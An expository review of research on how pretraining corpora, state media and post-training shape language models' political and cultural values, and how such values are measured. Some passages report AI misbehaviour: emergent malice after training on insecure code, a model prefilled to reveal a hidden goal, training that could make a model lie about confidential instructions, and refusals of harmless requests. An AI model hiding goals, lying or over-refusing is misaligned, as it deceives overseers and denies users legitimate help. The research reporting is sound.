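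Based on the other experiments, a discipline's text would probably affect a model's values, but we can't predict by how much. Fine-tuning ends with a few hundred examples on one theme, while a legal textbook is a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. The experiment on text about AI is closer to real pretraining, and 1% of the tokens was enough to have an effect. However, those documents described specific decisions and gave reasons for them. By analogy, court judgments, medical ethics cases and sermons should influence a model's values more than contract templates, drug tables or genealogies, though no one has tested this.

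The missing experiment is feasible. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so a baseline and one model for each of five disciplines would cost about $210,000 at the same size. Researchers would have to add the same number of tokens for each discipline, at the same stage of training, and write some of the text in more than one voice to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the kind of person who usually writes about it. They would also need to train each model several times, because the AI experiment trained each model only once and its strangest result remains unexplained as a result.

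## How slants in existing corpora reach a model's answers

Researchers can give a model a political slant by choosing its training text. Ordinary corpora have unplanned slants, which depend on who writes for the web, who lets programs copy their pages and which pages survive filtering. To find out whether these slants reach a model's answers, researchers can compare the answers with the training corpus if it is published. If the corpus is secret, they can look in the answers for a slant with wording distinctive enough to recognise.

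### Left and right in Olmo 2's training text

The Allen Institute for AI published all the text it used to train Olmo 2, so outsiders can check its political content. For *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues randomly sampled about 300,000 documents from the pretraining corpus, 200,000 from midtraining and about 500,000 from two stages of post-training. They excluded code and non-English text. They then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" included documents with no political content.

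| Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Midtraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference training | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

The post-training text is more lopsided but contains less politics. The instruction-tuning data also takes up only about 1/16,000 as much storage as the pretraining corpus, so nearly all the political text the model trains on comes from the earlier stages.

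Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also come from different kinds of site. Among the 25 most common sources in the pretraining sample, blogs supplied 17% of the right-leaning documents and 12% of the left-leaning ones, while news outlets supplied 7% of the right-leaning documents and 11% of the left-leaning ones. In midtraining, for which the developers chose higher-quality text, news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents, mainly from *The Guardian* and HuffPost, and only 1% of the right-leaning ones. The right-leaning midtraining text came almost entirely from blogs. Its other sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. Selecting for quality changed the kind of source much more than the balance between left and right. In the resulting text, the left's case is made mostly by professional journalists and the right's mostly by bloggers. This could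 affect how well a model trained on it argues for each side, but Ceron and colleagues didn't test that.

### What a correlation over eight issues can support

Ceron and colleagues next compared the text with the model's own views on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. For each issue they counted the documents in favour (S) and against (O) and calculated

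stance = (S − O) / (S + O).

For example, 300 documents in favour and 100 against give a stance of 0.5. The model's stance was measured with statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Across the eight issues, the correlation between the documents' stance and the model's averaged 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

With only eight points, a correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.98, even if the points were independent. They aren't independent, because people who want more environmental protection also tend to want a larger welfare state. A corpus and a model that both lean left will agree on most of the eight issues for that reason alone. The correlation therefore adds only a little to the finding that both lean left.

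The version of the classifier that judged stances on the eight issues scored 65% on average, where 100% is perfect, and only 53% on law and order. Random errors usually weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to explain a high one, but systematic errors could. The classifier is itself a language model, and if it tends to read ambiguous documents as supporting opinions that language models commonly express, the text will seem to match the model more closely than it does.

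False positives could distort the counts of left- and right-leaning documents, since about 94% of the pretraining documents were neutral. If the classifier mistook 2% of the neutral documents for left-leaning and none for right-leaning, nearly half of the left-leaning total would be spurious. Left-leaning documents would still outnumber right-leaning ones, but by about 1.5 to 1. The classifier scored between 71% and 82% in tests on news articles, speeches in Congress and 200 documents from the corpus. But news and speeches contain far more politics than the average web page, so these scores are a poor guide to the false positive rate.

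Ceron and colleagues suggest that the model's leaning begins in pretraining, because the correlation between the text's positions and the model's was already 0.88 for the pretraining text and the base model, and rose only to 0.93 later. This is plausible, but the text from different stages takes similar positions on many issues, so almost any stage's text would correlate with almost any stage's model. The base model also favoured an open foreign policy although the pretraining text took no clear side, which the number of documents for and against doesn't explain.

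The researchers say they found a correlation, not a cause. Feng and colleagues found that training small models on partisan text moved them towards the politics of that text, which makes a causal link more likely. Their experiments don't establish how much of Olmo 2's leaning comes from the balance of its corpus.

### Chinese state media in training text

Nobody outside the companies can repeat this audit on GPT or Claude, because their corpora are secret. *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, instead follows text with a distinctive origin. China's central government sends newspapers scripts to print. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on these scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call this material state-coordinated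 media and traced its influence in six studies that each depend on the ones before.

The first study looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl that includes 189 million Chinese documents. The researchers compared documents by the five-word sequences they contain. Two documents with 100 different sequences each would match if they shared at least 20. By this measure, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched. Among Chinese documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

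A share of 1.64% is more than twelve times the share of documents that matched text from Chinese Wikipedia, which was 0.13% by the same method.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the official articles, because standard government phrases spread across the Chinese web. The matches are therefore better evidence of how far official language reaches than of how many propaganda articles the corpus contains. A developer also couldn't remove this language just by blocking state newspapers.

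The second study tested whether commercial models had trained on such text. The researchers found 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, such as calls to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses", and gave models the first half of each. Five GPT and Claude models from 2024 or earlier reproduced the second half almost exactly for 3% to 10% of the phrases. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, even though the researchers estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were less predictable.

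### From the text to the answers

To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had previously been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news about the same topics from state-controlled media, and a third on general Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same instruction tuning in English. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics, and used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

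After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied it and called China a democracy.

The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a model that became slightly warmer in most answers would score the same as one that reversed its position. Comparing the kinds of text is more informative. All three made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, which learning from Chinese text in general can't fully explain.

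A journal referee objected that commercial models don't train almost entirely on propaganda, since their corpora also contain neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues accept that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. They also point out that the model trained on the news after the rest of its pretraining data, and late text tends to have more influence, as Tice and colleagues found for text about AI. The effect shrank when the researchers used Chinese translations of the instruction-tuning examples. It appeared again in Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't peculiar to one model.

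The change was largest for questions in Chinese. It carried over strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text, and less to Korean. English answers also changed, but less. One would expect this, because training on particular tokens has the most effect on text that contains them.

If commercial models had learned from state-coordinated media, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt. Both were shown in the same language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was the translation. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other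 questions. When an AI model judged the answers, the figure was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The fifth study found the same tendency with real questions that people had typed into ChatGPT and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Zhou and Zhang had already reported in 2024 that GPT's answers in English and Chinese were less consistent with each other about Chinese politics than about American politics. Waight and colleagues also linked such differences to identifiable text. The models they audited come from American companies, so the Chinese government's rules for developers can't explain the results.

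### The same pattern in other countries

The sixth study covered 37 countries, not including China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 political questions per country, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government and institutions. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the local language.

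The team has since repeated this with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Press freedom and favourable answers were still strongly negatively correlated (−0.89), and the newer models completed more of the state-media phrases than the older ones. *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, calls the pattern for GPT-5.5 "unmistakable".

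Unlike the original study, the repeat leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, according to *Cross-National Audit*. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. A model that refuses the most sensitive third of the questions could look more or less favourable than it is, so ranking the models by these scores would be unwise.

### Other explanations

The researchers repeated the comparison with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English, in case English text is unusually hostile to unfree countries and makes other languages look favourable by comparison. The pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when the comparison language was Chinese. They also checked whether some languages produce more favourable answers about everything, by asking about the United States and China in all the local languages. Answers in the languages of countries with less press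 freedom were generally no more favourable, although they did favour China somewhat.

Ordinary patriotism is harder to rule out. If people everywhere wrote fondly of their own governments, free countries should show the effect too, and they don't. But a free press publishes more criticism, so the effect may come from the criticism missing from unfree countries' text rather than the praise their governments add. The Llama experiment is consistent with this, since general pages from China's state-censored web also made the answers more favourable. Control of the media would be the cause in either case, but filtering out scripted articles would help less if the problem is missing criticism.

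Countries without a free press also differ from others in wealth and in how much they publish online. The web has far less Turkmen text than Swedish, and developers may do less post-training in Turkmen. The study across countries can't fully separate these influences. The case is much stronger for China because there is evidence for every step from the text to the answers, while for the other countries there is evidence only of the final pattern.

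A model might also treat the language of a question as a clue to who is asking. Someone who writes in Vietnamese probably lives in Vietnam or has family there, and an assistant trained to please its users might adapt its answers to the views such a user is likely to hold. Testing this requires varying the language and the user's stated country separately, as one audit of cultural values did.

### Whether asking in another language changes the values expressed

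*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how far three models' answers favoured the individual's freedom to choose (individualism) over duties to family and community (collectivism). Users wrote in English or their native language, with or without naming their country. The answers were more collectivist when users wrote in their native language, named their country, or did both than when they wrote in English without naming it.

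Naming the country had a larger effect than changing the language. In English prompts, it moved the three models' scores by 0.55 to 1.2 standard deviations. When the prompt already named the country, switching to the native language shifted answers in a direction that depended on the model, making Claude's slightly more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist.

The opposite results are difficult to explain by the training text alone. If a question in Hindi drew only on what people have written in Hindi, both models should shift in the same direction, unless their corpora are very different. Post-training may have taught the two models to respond to a change of language in different ways. The strong effect of naming a country also supports the idea that models adapt their answers to who the user appears to be. That might account for some of the differences in political answers, but it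 can't explain why scripted news changed Llama's answers when the questions stayed the same.

A model's languages also affect one another, because they share most of its parameters. Ceron and colleagues cite work by Weeber and others in which steering a model's political leaning in one language changed the views it expressed in others.

The choice of questions affects such measurements. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, warn that direct survey questions often produce neutral or cautious answers, which may conceal what the model would otherwise prefer. They turned survey questions into everyday dilemmas and measured the probability the model gave to each choice. They then tried to steer three open models towards the values of four cultures, along the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey, which polls people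 around the world. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Pushing a model along one dimension also moved it along the other. The two are also correlated in people's answers, so a model that adopts part of a culture's outlook may adopt the rest too.

### How prolific publishers come to dominate

The state-media studies suggest a more general mechanism, in which whoever publishes most, and most freely, has the largest influence on what a model learns. The loss explains why. Suppose that a fraction s of the passages about an election call it fair and the rest call it rigged. If the model gives "fair" the probability q, its average loss on that word is

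−[s ln q + (1 − s) ln(1 − q)],

which is lowest when q = s. A base model that has no other evidence about the election therefore learns to repeat the claims in the proportions it finds them, whichever one is true.

Those proportions depend on what a crawler can copy. This example starts with equal numbers of pages from state media and independent media:

| Situation | State pages | Independent pages | State share |
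|---|---|---|---|
| The crawler can copy everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 80% of independent pages are behind a paywall | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |
| Censors also delete half of the rest | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

State media can be free to read because governments fund them, while many independent newspapers need subscribers. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, reports that assistants searching the web often send users to state media because prominent Western outlets charge readers and most block AI companies' crawlers. Web search affects the sources an assistant cites and not its parameters, but outlets that need subscribers have the same incentive to restrict access for search as for training.

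A thousand extra pages hardly matter in a subject that already has ten million. Waight and colleagues therefore expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats its main ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language with little training text and few speakers elsewhere. Removing duplicates is only a partial remedy. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but deduplication doesn't catch pages that share a few paragraphs.

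The researchers also tested the idea outside politics by asking three models, in 56 languages, at what age a child should receive a given vaccine dose. They compared the answers with the official schedules of 59 countries. In every language, the most common answer matched the American schedule. When the local schedule for a dose differed from the American one, the models still gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. So a large body of English text can outweigh a local health ministry's guidance even when the question is in the local language.

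Ministries had more influence where their country was home to nearly all the speakers of its language. For doses scheduled at a different age than in the United States, GPT-4o gave the local age about 17% of the time for countries with 98% of their language's speakers, and 8% for countries with 60%. Waight and colleagues take this as support for their theory. But the questions didn't name a country, and some of the difference could arise simply because a language spoken in several countries is a weaker clue to which schedule the user needs.

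### Disciplines and schools of thought

The same mechanism could favour some academic schools over others, but there seems to be no direct evidence that it does. If a school of psychotherapy put all its manuals and case reports online while its critics published in journals that charge for access, a crawler would collect far more from the school than from its critics. If the school's followers also described their ideas in the same few phrases, the school would meet the first two of Waight and colleagues' conditions.

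It might partly meet the third too. A school's technical vocabulary is a little like a language that few outsiders write in, so a question phrased in its terms could draw mainly on text by its followers. The same question in plain words might produce a more critical answer. Researchers could test this by asking about several small schools in both ways and checking whether the two answers differ more for schools that publish more free text than their critics do.

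An academic school's slant probably affects a model less than state media does. Critics of the school usually write in the same language as its followers, and nobody censors them. Textbooks and encyclopedias often describe both sides, and developers can give them extra weight. In a large field such as economics, no single school is likely to supply most of the text. The risk is greater for a minor therapy or a local historical controversy that only enthusiasts write about. Models can learn to discount a source that the rest of the corpus contradicts, but on such a subject there may be little other text.

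## How post-training changes an outlook, and how outlook is measured

A slanted corpus can slant a base model, but most people use a model that has also been through post-training. To find out what post-training changes, researchers ask a model the same questions before and after it. The questions usually come from surveys written for people.

### Giving a survey to a model

Researchers normally ask a model each survey question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so they repeat each question and average the results. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave each of eight models two questionnaires ten times. They also shuffled the options in the multiple-choice questionnaire, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

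An assistant asked about abortion will often list the arguments on both sides, so researchers force a choice by telling the model to reply only with a number or a letter. Some models still refuse. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models whether each of 19 actions could be justified. Five models refused some of the questions in all 20 attempts, and the researchers left them out of that comparison, which shows how a survey can miss the most cautious models.

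Researchers can also ignore the reply and read the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token. This also works for most base models, which might otherwise continue the questionnaire instead of answering it.

The scores are hard to interpret without a human sample for comparison. One of the questionnaires that Lopez-Sola and colleagues used has 18 statements about whether the world is a good place, and 5,171 adults had already answered it. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating for the world's safety was 2.88, with a standard deviation of 0.91. A model that scored 1.97 would be one standard deviation below that average, lower than roughly five in six of these adults. The sample was self-selected and mostly American, so it does not represent humanity as a whole well.

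### How finished models compare with people

In June 2026, *The Economist* gave 25 models questions from the World Values Survey, which places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), the models were often more secular, and more concerned with civil rights and the environment, than the average person in any country surveyed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash went beyond even Sweden. No model reflected the values of Latin America or Africa.

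The only model outside the self-expression half of the map was talkie, the vintage model trained on pre-1931 text. *More biases of AI models* (2026), which quotes the magazine's article, reports that talkie rated God as extremely important and was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". It also put more weight on law and order than any of the leading models. This is some of the first published evidence that a vintage model's attitudes differ from those of modern models in the expected direction, but talkie is also smaller than those models and had different post-training.

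*The Economist* also used questions from a survey of American voters. Most models answered like Democrats, and only DeepSeek V3.2 was socially conservative. But the models disagreed on particular questions, such as whether very rich people usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed that they do, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed.

Haslett and colleagues tested whether a model's values depend on where its developer is based. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about moral concerns, such as loyalty and fairness, and the 19 questions about what can be justified. They compared each model's pattern of answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people, using a similarity measure that works like a correlation. On the 19 questions, the models' answers were more similar to Americans' than to Chinese people's, by 0.30.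 This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was a Chinese national reduced the difference only slightly. The questionnaire about moral concerns separates the two populations less well, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But the models' answers leaned towards the Americans' much more strongly than the average Chinese answers did.

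The shared lean could come from the large amount of English in most corpora or from similar post-training. Comparisons of finished models can't distinguish these explanations.

### The same model before and after

Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that all eight models, from six developers, described the world more bleakly than people did. The models' average was below the human average on all four of the questionnaire's scales. The gap was largest on the scale for whether the world is alive, meaning that it has intentions and isn't just a machine. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on the other three scales.

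To see where the bleakness came from, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training.

| Scale | What a high score means | Human average | Base Llama | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The world is a good place overall | 3.35 | Within the human range | Fell below the range |
| Safe | It is safe and cooperative | 2.88 | Within the human range | Fell below the range |
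| Enticing | It is full of things worth exploring | 3.83 | Just below the range | No significant change |
| Alive | It has intentions | 3.01 | Within the human range | Fell below the range |

The three drops in score are not independent, because every statement on the Good scale also belongs to one of the other scales. A lower safety score automatically lowers the Good score.

The researchers suggest that harmlessness training may be the cause, since a model that learns to look for danger in requests may come to describe the world as dangerous. They cite work by Junsol Kim and others on smaller models, in which disabling the internal pattern behind refusals moved the models' beliefs closer to people's. With only one pair of models, they can't tell which part of Llama's post-training was responsible.

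Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared which countries the models in seven such pairs favoured. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the second country shoots it down, killing the crew. The model has to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours one country should change its answer between the two questions, while one that just prefers the letter "A" won't. The researchers wrote 79 scenarios and based their main results on the 31 in which the answers usually changed. They used 28 pairs of countries and averaged the results over both orders of the countries' names.

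They measured the preference in log-odds. For a choice between China and another country, this is

ln [P(China) / P(other country)],

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Zero means no preference, positive numbers favour China and negative numbers favour the other country. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which corresponds to a 46% chance of choosing China and isn't significantly different from zero. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1, which is a 95% chance.

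Qwen was an extreme case. These are the results in English for the four Chinese models:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models all moved against China, so six of the seven moved towards their developer's side. If each direction were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the changes gives 3.2%, but seven pairs are too few for a firm conclusion about developers in general.

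When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and disfavoured Bretherland, which sounds English. This suggests its preference didn't depend only on what it had read about China. Telling Qwen to be as neutral as possible roughly halved its preference for China on the question of which side was more justified.

Bladon and Bent conclude that bias about countries begins in post-training. Their evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because a base model may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't bring out. Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its preference between them means very little. GLM's supposed base model behaved so differently from the others that the researchers suspect it had already been trained on instructions. Their result is compatible with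 the audit of Olmo 2, which traced that model's political leaning to pretraining, since a model can pick up views on welfare at one stage and a preference between countries at another.

Qwen's strong preference for China also contrasts with the American pattern of values that Haslett and colleagues found in larger Qwen models. A Chinese developer has an obvious reason to adjust answers about China's conduct and less reason to adjust answers about divorce. But Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any developer intended these changes or caused them as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

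### Tracing values to post-training data

Comparing a base model with a finished one doesn't show which step of post-training caused the differences between them. The Allen Institute published a version of Olmo 3 7B from each step, so researchers could track 265 values, such as responsiveness to trauma and enjoyment of luxury, from one step to the next. They used about 44,000 requests that each involved a choice between two values.

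Instruction tuning and preference training changed the model's values most. Instruction tuning, which included examples about safety, made the model more cautious, and preference training then made it less so. Reinforcement learning had little effect, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

The researchers also tried to predict such changes from the training data. For each value, they compared the model's internal representations of the training examples with its representations of answers that expressed the value. The predictions were usually better than chance, and 1% of the data gave similar predictions to the full set. But many of the 265 values rose and fell with the model's readiness to refuse requests, so much of the apparent change in values was a single change in how readily the model refused.

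### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one theory of why post-training has such broad effects, which is that it selects a character. To predict its corpus, a model has to imitate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, so the theory predicts that training a model to give answer y to request x will make the Assistant more like someone who would give that answer.

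This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious. It also explains why the effect disappears when the requests in the training examples ask for insecure code, because writing the same code is then a sign of obedience. For the same reason, Marks and colleagues advise against training a model to deny that it has confidential instructions. They predict that this would make it more willing to lie in general, whereas training it to say that it can't reveal the instructions would not.

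Some of the Assistant's odder behaviour also seems to come from the corpus. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal, and post-training is unlikely to have encouraged that answer.

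Activity inside the models also suggests that post-training builds on a character the model could already imitate. Christina Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity that indicates how much a model is behaving like the Assistant. The same pattern exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

If the theory is right, the weighting of training data influences a model's outlook even after heavy post-training, because it determines which characters the model can imitate well. This fits the finding by Tice and colleagues that documents about well-behaved AIs still had an effect after post-training.

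The theory is hard to test. Models sometimes behave as no character would. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, answered that it was incorrect and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tries and fails to portray a consistent character. That may be true, but if every strange answer counts as a failed portrayal, very little could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains, and the side effects that Hunter and colleagues measured suggest that it isn't the whole explanation.

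### Written constitutions

Most preference training leaves the desired character implicit in thousands of individual choices. Anthropic also describes that character in a document it calls a constitution. Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced the original method in 2022. A model criticises its own answer using a written principle and revises it, and developers then train the model on the revised answers. Preference training follows, with an AI judge picking whichever answer fits a principle better. The constitution thus affects the parameters through many small judgements.

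The principles that Anthropic published in 2023 were short instructions to the judge. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reproduces many of them. One is to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and another is to choose the response least likely to offend a non-Western cultural tradition. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces the principles to sources that include the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot.

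The current constitution, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, addresses Claude directly and relies more on judgement and broad values such as wisdom than on rigid rules. Marks and colleagues see it partly as a way to create a character that the corpus lacks. For example, developers may want a model to be comfortable with being switched off, but few people or fictional robots are, so the model has little to imitate.

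Critics object that a constitution written by a few people may narrow a model's values. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested this with 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen mainly because countries disagree about them. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each question five times. It gave the same answer every time to 40 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers. On 31 of the 47, its answer fell outside the range of average answers across all 90 countries.

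For instance, Claude chose 10 out of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, while national averages ranged from 1.12 to 9.02. Its answers overall were closest to Germany's, and the United States was the 14th closest. Pourdavood's explanation is that a principle such as "choose the least discriminatory response" has no stopping point, so a judge that applies it repeatedly will push the model to the end of the scale.

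This comparison makes Claude look more extreme than it is, because it sets a single respondent against national averages. Suppose 80% of a country's people answer 10 and the rest answer 5. The average is 9, so a model that answers 10 is above the average even though it gives the same answer as four-fifths of the population. A fairer comparison would count how many individuals give Claude's combination of answers. It would probably still show that Claude's values are narrow, since Claude's answers vary less than those of the people in any country.

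The test also doesn't show that the constitution was the cause. It didn't include a version of Claude trained without a constitution, and *The Economist* found that models from Google and Alibaba went even further than Sweden. Pourdavood accepts that the corpus and human feedback may also have contributed. The model dates from 2025, before the current constitution, so we can't tell from the results whether the newer document has the same effect.

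Having a broader group of people write a model's constitution could reduce the model's bias. In an experiment that Pourdavood cites, about 1,000 people helped write a constitution, and the model trained on it showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's version. However, all the contributors were American.

### How firmly the answers hold

A survey result is evidence of a model's outlook only if it stays about the same when details that shouldn't matter, such as wording, change. Some results meet this condition. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded all 18 statements about the world, the models' scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99. This also makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing answers to a questionnaire in their training data.

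Telling the models that they were philosophers or tax accountants barely changed how good or safe they rated the world. It had more effect on their answers to the multiple-choice questionnaire, which covers human nature, morality, authority and similar subjects. As tax accountants, the models gave answers that moved towards accepting hierarchy. Their answers changed most when the prompt said that they helped clients evade taxes.

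Longer text had a larger effect. The researchers let two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages, then gave the model the questionnaires with the conversation still in its prompt. Scores rose on all four scales, which brought the models closer to people. Their answers also became more relativist about truth and morality. Much of the gloom in a fresh conversation may therefore fade in a long one, at least one as open-ended as these.

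The preferences a model expresses also depend on the task it is given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has cooler people or which is more democratic. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

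The researchers then used choices between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving a million dollars, to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The order of the outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the ratios between their values varied. If a life is worth 3 units and a million dollars 1.5, for example, the ratio, or exchange rate, is 2. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

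That figure somewhat exaggerates the instability, because it compares the two most different settings out of five. The typical difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55. A ratio can also jump when its denominator is close to zero. But some of the changes matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven regions of the world. It never did so when writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when given no particular setting.

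Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the reader expects. A person can write a provocative Reddit post without necessarily having changed their mind. But Trhlik and colleagues point out that a question with no task attached is also a particular setting, and often an unusual one. Tests that use only bare questions may therefore measure models in a situation that most users never create.

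Claude's answers on divisive moral questions were much firmer. Pourdavood turned the survey questions into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay and whose own parents disapprove. Adding that the user was writing from Egypt, Sweden or one of ten other countries changed the position Claude's advice implied by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. Claude explicitly left the matter to the user's culture or values in only 3.5% of its answers.

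This seems to conflict with *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, which found that naming a country made models' advice, including Claude's, more collectivist. The most likely reason is that the audit measured how much weight the advice gave to family and community, while many of Pourdavood's questions were about equal rights and tolerance. An assistant might tell a user in Egypt to think more about their parents' wishes without ever telling them to reject a gay son.

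The format of a question can have a larger effect on whether a model answers than on what it answers. Claude refused 15% of the time when instructed to complete a survey and 44% of the time without that instruction. On the questions it answered both ways, its answers correlated at 0.98.

### From answers to conduct

Even a stable answer may not predict what a model does. Bladon and Bent checked their results by asking the seven post-trained models to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing a country. For six of them, the model's probabilities still favoured the same side. But Qwen's preference for China fell from 2.91 (18 to 1) in the forced choice to 0.84 when it wrote an explanation first, and its actual choices were almost evenly divided.

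Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested conduct more directly by sending the models 300 harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and medicine. A prompt about mindfulness and care for all beings made the models describe the world as safer and handle more of the harmful requests safely. Post-training also made Llama's responses safer, but it made Llama describe the world as less safe. A model's score for seeing the world as safe is therefore not enough by itself to predict safe conduct.

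Agreement with the view that moral standards are relative looked like a more promising measure. When a prompt increased a model's agreement, the model tended to give more safe responses (a correlation of 0.66). But it also tended to refuse more harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (0.53), so part of the link may just be a tendency to refuse. Long conversations also made most of the models safer, but for DeepSeek even a conversation about arithmetic had this effect, so the improvement may not have required a change in worldview.

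*Values in the Wild* (2025) examined the values that Claude expresses in real conversations and found that they depended strongly on the task. For example, healthy boundaries came up especially often in advice about relationships. More than half of the values were practical or concerned with knowledge, such as accuracy, and surveys about religion and politics hardly cover values of these kinds.

None of these studies followed a model through a long task in which its values could affect the outcome. Only a test on sorting job applications can show whether a model that favours equality in a survey also treats candidates equally.

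### When "outlook" is a fair word

Whether a model has an outlook depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 has one on the equality of men and women, because its position stayed the same in survey answers and in advice, with and without a survey instruction, and whichever country the user named. Llama's bleak view of the world also counts as an outlook, although it may not last through a long conversation. The rate at which a model trades money for lives doesn't count, because it depends too much on what the model is writing. Qwen's preference for China is borderline, because it appeared in several wordings and with invented countries but largely disappeared from the model's choices when the model gave its reasons first.

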